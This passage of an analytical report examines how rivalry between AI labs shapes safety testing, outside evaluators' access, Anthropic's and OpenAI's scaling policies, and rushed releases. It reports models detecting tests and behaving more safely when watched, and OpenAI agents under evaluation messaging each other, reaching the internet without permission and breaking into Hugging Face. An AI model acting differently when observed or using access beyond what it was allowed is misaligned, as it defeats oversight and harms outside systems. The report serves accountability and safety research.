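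None of these forecasts concerned cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, experts instead overestimated how many people with AI would finish. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Experts have clearly underestimated how well models do on tests, but it is much less clear that they have underestimated the effects of models outside tests. Lab leaders made the most accurate forecasts, so they have less excuse than outside testers for being surprised by their own models.

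### The price of harder tests

A cyber test that no model can have memorized needs software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark from such flaws. Details of a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 41 flaws, the number in ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million. A responsible tester would also want to report the flaws, and each one would lose its value as a secret test once the software's maker fixed it.

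One frontier lab dismissed Canal's concern, saying its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would be cheaper, but the systems there belong to other people. OpenAI's method of using flaws published after a model's training data ended is a better way to save money. But it tests only whether a model can exploit known flaws, and the next model may have seen them in training.

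Computing costs also rise as models become more capable. Harder tasks take longer, and testers have to repeat each one many times to measure how often a model succeeds. All these causes are mainly financial, and they affect outside evaluators most, since a few million dollars is very little to a leading lab. But chips that run tests cannot train the next model or serve customers at the same time, and a lab with a close rival loses more by diverting them to testing.

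### What outside testers can see

Outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and each needs ten two-hour attempts, for a total of 4,000 hours. A tester who can run ten attempts at once needs almost 17 days, while one who can run 100 at once needs less than two days.

METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for its preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It ran a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Evaluators working this way can catch faulty reasoning, but they would have trouble detecting errors in the figures the developer gives them.

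Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on the companies' goodwill and "have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from this dependence. It explains the limits on access better than the price of benchmarks, because governments would still bid up the price of zero-days even if the law required labs to give testers access.

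Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers worry about privacy and security, while evaluators need to keep their test questions private. If a lab saw the questions, it could train its model on them. Labs restrict access partly because of rivals, but a lab without rivals would still have reason to do so, because criminals and foreign states also want its models.

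### Abilities and behavior that tests miss

Testers try to draw out a model's best performance with good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts, which researchers call elicitation. They rarely succeed completely. METR expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Users have months to find improvements that testers missed. AISI therefore recommends testing a model again after release when its maker adds tools, or when outsiders publish something that lets users get more out of it. More testing time would reduce this technical problem but not eliminate it, because testers cannot use tools that do not exist yet.

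Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and they then behave differently, often more safely. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests and then act differently in real use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the ability was growing. When researchers suppressed models' awareness of being tested, covert harmful behavior increased. Models may therefore behave well in ordinary tests partly because they recognize that they are being tested.

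When models can recognize tests, evidence about how they will behave is weakened more than evidence about what they can do. A model that builds a working exploit in a test has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is being tested might hold back. This problem has a technical cause and would remain without competition between developers.

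### Why labs write that they "cannot rule out" a danger

Tests can miss a danger that exists. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 500 times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. After 100 failures in a row, testers can rule out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These calculations also assume that the testers use the model as skillfully as an attacker would.

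Once a model passes every test that is easier than the real danger, a lab can no longer argue that the model is safe but still has no proof that it is dangerous, so the lab can accurately say, "We cannot rule it out." This happened with the written biology tests.

OpenAI used these words about Astra on August 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the finding led the company to expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In cybersecurity, a lab can then run a test nearly as hard as a real attack, and OpenAI had a firmer answer by September 1. Biology has no acceptable equivalent of such a test, so a lab may be unable to rule out a biological capability for years.

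Better access does not always settle the question either. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research.

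### Learning from limited release

If tests are this uncertain, a lab could release a model in small steps and learn from what happens, which AI developers call iterative deployment. This is reasonable because thousands of users try things that no test team would think of, and a mistake affects fewer people if the lab catches it early. A lab that waits for a perfect test might also never release the model. To get the full benefit of iterative deployment, a lab has to compare incidents with its earlier test results, as Apollo Research recommends, and find out which tests predicted trouble.

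How much a lab learns depends on how often a dangerous model would cause visible harm. Suppose it thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous:

- In cybersecurity, a dangerous model might lead to a detectable attack within a year 95% of the time. A year without one then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 5%.
- In biology, a dangerous model might lead to an attack within a year only 5% of the time. A year without one lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%.

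The argument is therefore fairly strong for cyber risk, but it still has gaps. Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. If a lab releases a model only to trusted defenders, the lab learns what skilled people can do with it, but very little about whether the safeguards would stop criminals. A wider release would show whether they do, but people outside the lab would be harmed if the safeguards failed.

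A lab learns little about biological risk from a limited release. It can count how often its filters block legitimate research and can notice suspicious users, as Anthropic did with the scientists in its September report, but it does not learn how much the model would have helped them finish a weapon. A lab can partly separate cyber risk from biological risk by releasing a model for programming while blocking sensitive biology, provided the block works.

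### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals can cause harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, according to Axios. His view conflicts with the premise of iterative deployment, that the danger begins when outsiders get the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, before any release, so delaying release would not have prevented the break-in.

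Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a lab's monitoring and internal rules as on the model, and that testers with only ordinary access to the model cannot examine those. Apollo would get more work if labs adopted its advice, but the breach is good evidence for its argument.

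OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A rival that skipped it could spend that money on capabilities, so monitoring, though mainly a financial burden, is also a competitive one.

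Hobbhahn's point applies less to biological misuse, because before release only employees, invited testers and anyone who has stolen the model can ask it for help. Testing during training still helps, because it gives a lab more time to build safeguards before the model is finished.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. Rivalry seems to have helped here, at least in getting the promise made.

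Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

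OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* detail two of the pilots.

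| Assessor and lab | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; redactions in set categories | Сизов |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work | Apollo Research |
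| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Transluce |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the program does not meet Altman's pledge, but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

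METR's work at Anthropic shows that even an evaluator with extensive access may be unable to publish much of its evidence. Its assessment of AI research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers," so competition directly limited what outsiders could learn. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it described in October.

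Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The complaint about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners stationed in banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation. The complaint about independence is weaker, since METR takes no payment for this work and publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about the warning threshold.

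Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards exist yet for evaluators' access or reporting. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

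The Apollo and Transluce pilots mainly test whether models behave as their developers intend. That is relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but it does not measure how much a model would help a human attacker. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk. Access is not enough even for the right specialists, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators also need tests that others can repeat.

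### Delays that would remain without a rival

Even if a lab had no competitors, its models would outgrow its benchmarks, and its testers would miss abilities that users later discovered and struggle to evaluate models that detect when they are being tested. The lab would also still pay high prices for zero-days. Slower development would keep each test useful for longer and give testers more time to try better tools, but the decisive biological experiment would remain unacceptable however much time they had.

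A lab that faced no competition would have no commercial reason to hide evidence from other developers, and it would lose less by using chips for tests or giving outside testers another month. It might also have less reason to invite them in, since it would feel no pressure to match other labs' promises. Competition therefore explains a good deal about how long outsiders can test and what they can publish, but much less about why the tests themselves are weak.

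Some of the testing delay caused by competition could disappear even if the labs keep competing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The exercise covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, not misuse by outsiders. But an assessment on a shared schedule doesn't have to fit between a model's completion and its launch, and no lab falls behind the other three by taking part.

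## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Testing protects people only if labs act on the results. A safety framework is supposed to settle in advance how a lab will respond, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that their response can depend on what other labs do. Outsiders usually have to guess whether a rival influenced a lab's decision, so these written policies are the most direct evidence that competition shapes safety rules. Looser rules don't necessarily make models less safe, and there is little sign so far that they have.

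### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI.

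Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic could now lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to regulate. The commitment therefore already depended on what rivals did 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. Many people still took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

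Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. In biology, for example, Anthropic still commits to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned.

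Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

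In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides its rivals. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety. It also said that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for any company acting alone. Even a lab without competitors would have this last problem. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

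The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a very expensive pause. The timing of the change is some evidence for this. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed that threshold and a duty to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed it. Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 anyway.

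Anthropic had loosened its safety policy before without citing rivals. In May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would not much affect that danger. The argument may be right, but the change shows that a lab can ease its own requirements just as they take effect, even without citing a competitor.

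### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has an appendix on competitors with the same three scenarios as version 3.0:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
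- Competitors have strong safety measures. There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has found a better protection. If there is strong evidence that it is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay.

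The list leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The policy therefore does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, although this is the competitive situation that worries people most. In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover. It describes this as a clarification, since it was always free to pause, and gives no test for when it would do so.

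"Highly capable" also has a narrower meaning than readers might expect, since it refers to automating AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year's improvements in computing power and algorithms together equal a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase.

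A model could therefore be exceptionally good at cyberattacks or at designing pathogens without triggering either duty to delay. It is unclear how soon the duties might apply. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the threshold is no longer far off. But that estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy requires AI progress as a whole to be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI.

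The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability that Anthropic was still assessing, but version 3.0 dropped the reference. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that cyber risks were unlikely to become catastrophic. Six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners because of its cyber capabilities. No capability threshold in the policy required this, so the policy's text is a poor guide to how cautious Anthropic will be. Anthropic could also drop such a restriction without breaking a written rule.

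Anthropic's commitments in biology are fixed, but it can change the threshold at which they apply. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19. It also made the threshold harder to reach by requiring that a model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Without test results scored under both definitions, people outside the company can't tell which change has the larger effect.

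### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability there and protects it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a short version that says only that OpenAI may adjust its requirements. The stricter full text requires OpenAI to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

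Rivals can also influence a decision less visibly. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects the result. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a release look acceptable without OpenAI using the clause that attracted the criticism.

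The policies differ most in what happens when a lab doesn't know enough about its rivals. The table uses Williams and Freund's account of the older versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Policy | Starting point | How rivals can change it | If evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if protections fall behind | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency | The pause commitment stands |
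| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if protections fall behind | May lower protections if another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | The pause commitment stands |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections in biology, with no general duty to pause | Must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals are careful | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model | May lower safeguards if a rival has a comparable model without them | The safeguards stand |

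OpenAI's policy lets it do less on safety only if it has evidence that a rival is being careless. Anthropic has to do more only when there is evidence that its rivals are being careful. Labs know little about one another's unreleased models, so in most close races they will lack either kind of evidence, which makes OpenAI's written rule the stricter one. But Anthropic's promise on biology is firmer than OpenAI's, because nothing a rival does can release Anthropic from it.

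In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical capability. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It did not say whether the competitor clause would stay. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 framework.

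Anthropic says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of the first version. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in. If all three labs believe this, each has less reason to expect the others to follow if it shows restraint.

### Whether releases became less safe

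The existence of these clauses does not prove that a lab released a more dangerous model because of a rival. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 weakened the commitment to add stronger protections later but did not lower any already in place. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. It said in August that it had slowed some of its work on Astra and other models because of its security failures and the model's capabilities, and it did not cite a rival as a reason to do less.

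A change in practice would be better evidence than a change in wording. Anthropic's loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August may be an example. If the filters now also block fewer dangerous requests, the change could break the promise to keep protections at least as robust as before. Readers may eventually be able to check, because the policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy changes of this kind in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

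Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A report that admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They consider the loss limited, since they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

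Labs have copied one another's precautions too. Anthropic says that its old policy prompted it to develop filters for chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies then added similar ones. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, but it fits the idea that competitors can raise one another's safety standards when the protections are affordable.

### Would pausing alone help?

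Anthropic's case against pausing alone depends on how its rivals would respond. If they carried on at the same speed, the main effect of a pause would be that Anthropic lost its place. But in Gan's model, rivals ease off when one lab slows down, so slowing down alone still achieves roughly a quarter of the improvement that a shared rule would.

The argument also assumes that the lab making it is more careful than those that would overtake it. Any lab can believe this about itself. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each carry on because they believe the other two are less careful, none of them pauses, and at most one of them is right. An outsider therefore needs evidence that a lab is more careful than its rivals before accepting the argument from it.

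A pause could also work as a signal. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have convinced people that it considered the danger serious, and that governments might have acted. Anthropic answers that its evidence is too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. This is a fair point for biology but a weaker one for cyberattacks, because a lab can demonstrate that its model breaks into well-protected software.

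The case against pausing also does not apply to every precaution. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 protections on its own and at reasonable cost. Filters and monitoring slow a lab down much less than halting development, so a rival's carelessness is a weaker excuse for leaving them out. Williams and Freund accept the distinction between what one company can do and what the industry should do, but think Anthropic could have promised to do more by itself, such as setting minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval for the most capable models.

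They still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. An unkept promise gives false reassurance, and they point out that using the old exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Under the new policy, Anthropic still has some reason to decide that a model falls just short of highly capable, because declaring that it qualifies can lead to a delay or a compulsory outside review.

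### Promises that wait for each other

A conditional promise to hold back can work if the labs are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, the outcome depends on where the labs start. If two labs each promise to be careful once the other is, both can keep their promises forever without either becoming careful. Under its older policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if others fell short. Williams and Freund observe that the new policy reverses this: Anthropic starts from a lower standard and raises it if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The older approach resembles the strategy of starting safely and then copying the opponent, which did best at the highest risk level in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation.

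Judging a model's risk relative to rivals' models creates a similar problem. Suppose three labs offer equally capable models with weak filters, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each lab can truthfully say that strengthening its own filters would not stop the attack, because the attacker would use another model. If all three strengthened their filters, the attack would fail. A rule based only on the risk that each lab adds would therefore let all three leave their filters weak. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival reduces this problem, but the acceptable standard still depends on that rival's.

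Anthropic tries to avoid this by also reporting risk in absolute terms. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their models and protections, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. This gives the public some warning but does not stop the release.

### Who decides what rivals are doing

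Anthropic and OpenAI judge their rivals themselves, and neither company's policy lets an outsider reject its account of its competitors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

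The evidence is often poor as well. OpenAI's clause is easiest to apply when the rival has already released its model, because anyone can then test the safeguards. Anthropic's duties to delay depend on models that other companies may still be building in secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The requirement for strong evidence about every close competitor is especially hard to meet. If four close competitors are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence of this for each one, it will have that evidence for all four only 41% of the time.

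Much also depends on how Anthropic interprets "soon", which the policy does not define. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. If a similar lag held for AI research and "soon" meant a year, the developers of these models would count as close competitors. Anthropic could then hardly claim a clear lead, and it would need evidence that those developers were careful too. If "soon" meant a month, both duties to delay would apply more often, and Anthropic would be less free to continue.

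An evaluator with access to several labs, under an arrangement like METR's shared assessment of four companies' internal models, could give each lab better evidence of whether the others met a standard without revealing their secrets. Anthropic's policy goes further and says that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had done by March 2026. Amodei has since called publicly for slower growth in capabilities, but Anthropic's duty to delay in a close race still depends on its own view of its competitors.

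## Signs that release deadlines shortened safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI have said in writing that a rival's conduct can change their own safety measures. Evidence that this has already happened would come from signs of haste in particular releases, such as a launch date close to a rival's, a shorter test period, a late or missing safety report, or internal messages that cite a deadline.

Each sign also has harmless explanations. Automated tests can do in hours what people used to do in weeks. Faster training produces more models, so launches come closer together even if nobody cuts a test short. A small update to a model that a lab has already tested needs less new testing. Evidence fully supports the argument about competition only if it shows that a lab left out useful safety work to meet a deadline, and that the deadline mattered because of a rival.

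### A crowded autumn

On August 27, 2026, Jackson and Ford expected OpenAI and Anthropic to release new models imminently (*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026). Google and Meta soon released models too. The October and November entries below come mainly from Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) and from posts by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, including *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

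| Date in 2026 | Lab | Model | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Date of the Critical rating; a small group of testers got access first |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Public version of Mythos 5.1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponed after OpenAI's own researchers raised safety concerns |
| October 12 | Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Meta's most capable models |
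| By late October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | |
| October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users only |
| By November 9 | Meta | Muse Ember | Low-cost model |
| By mid-November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Google's fourth model in seven weeks |

Google released four models in seven weeks, an average of little more than two weeks between launches. It may have tested each one for longer than that, because a lab can develop and test several models at once. The models also needed different amounts of new testing. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, a real advance, but Google gave it only to selected users at first.

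Some releases would fall close together by chance. If a lab's three rivals each released a model once every six weeks, on a random day, the chance that at least one of them launched within three days of any given release by that lab would be about 42%. Labs also choose dates for reasons other than their rivals' launches. Anthropic, for example, listed its shares on November 19 and may have wanted its best model on sale by then.

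Even labs that deliberately release models close together may not have cut their testing short. A lab that has finished its tests can hold a model back to launch on the same day as a rival and share the attention, and the delay gives its testers more time. Release dates therefore show how often labs launch models, but provide almost no evidence of how well they tested them. A missing safety report would be a clearer sign of shortened safety work, but Anthropic published system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra.

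### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut testing time. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) retells the account. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and they found some worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week with o3 before its launch, and one o3 tester called the change "reckless".

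Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This could be true even if the figures are right, since automation that made testers ten times as fast would let them repeat 60 days of work in six. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of, and testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities partly because they didn't know what to look for.

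The testers also said that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released, or cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new model. Automation does not solve this problem. A lab can defend the practice if the released model differs little from the tested one, but otherwise customers get a product that nobody has tested.

TechBriefly attributes the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead as open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek gained ground. This is plausible, but the testers are a much better source on how many days they had than on the reason, because outside testers would not normally be present when executives chose the launch date.

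In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with new models where they used to get weeks. Such complaints have now continued for more than a year, but these testers did not name a lab, so no lab could respond. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is somewhat longer than these testers described but far short of six months.

Comparing system cards could show whether test periods shrank. The comparison would require the date each lab finished the final version of its model, the number of days each tester had with it, and some measure of how much the model had changed. Labs seldom publish all three, so the public figures on test periods come from a handful of anecdotes, and the people most likely to speak to a reporter are those who felt rushed.

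### The emails at OpenAI

The most direct evidence comes from a New York Times article of September 29, 2026, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Times saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security protocols.

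In this case, unlike with the testers' complaints, the employees named a specific gap before anything went wrong. Executives gave the release schedule as their reason for pressing on, so the motive doesn't have to be inferred from the timing.

OpenAI later confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not monitored the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during the cyber tests that led to the intrusion. It said it did use such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. An unnamed OpenAI employee had already told Booth, for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

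OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some protections during these tests. It wanted to measure what the models could do, and refusals would have hidden their abilities. Monitoring the models would not have interfered with the measurement in the same way, so this reason does not explain why monitors were missing. OpenAI already had the technology, so the omission seems to reflect its priorities rather than technical limits.

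Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI improved the system after the incident, using what it learned about the models' behavior. The version available in early July might have missed more.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the Times article by saying that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that its safety work needed to improve faster. His reply, as summarized there, does not dispute that executives cited the schedule.

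The emails don't mention competitors, and managers at a company without any would also set release dates and dislike missing them. In the same article, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about hardening its systems. Saxe is an informed outsider and may well be right, but his comment isn't a firsthand account of why OpenAI chose those dates.

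### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop the intrusion after the emails as well. Its own account and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, give the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board; the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
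| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected service and resumes cyber tests |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
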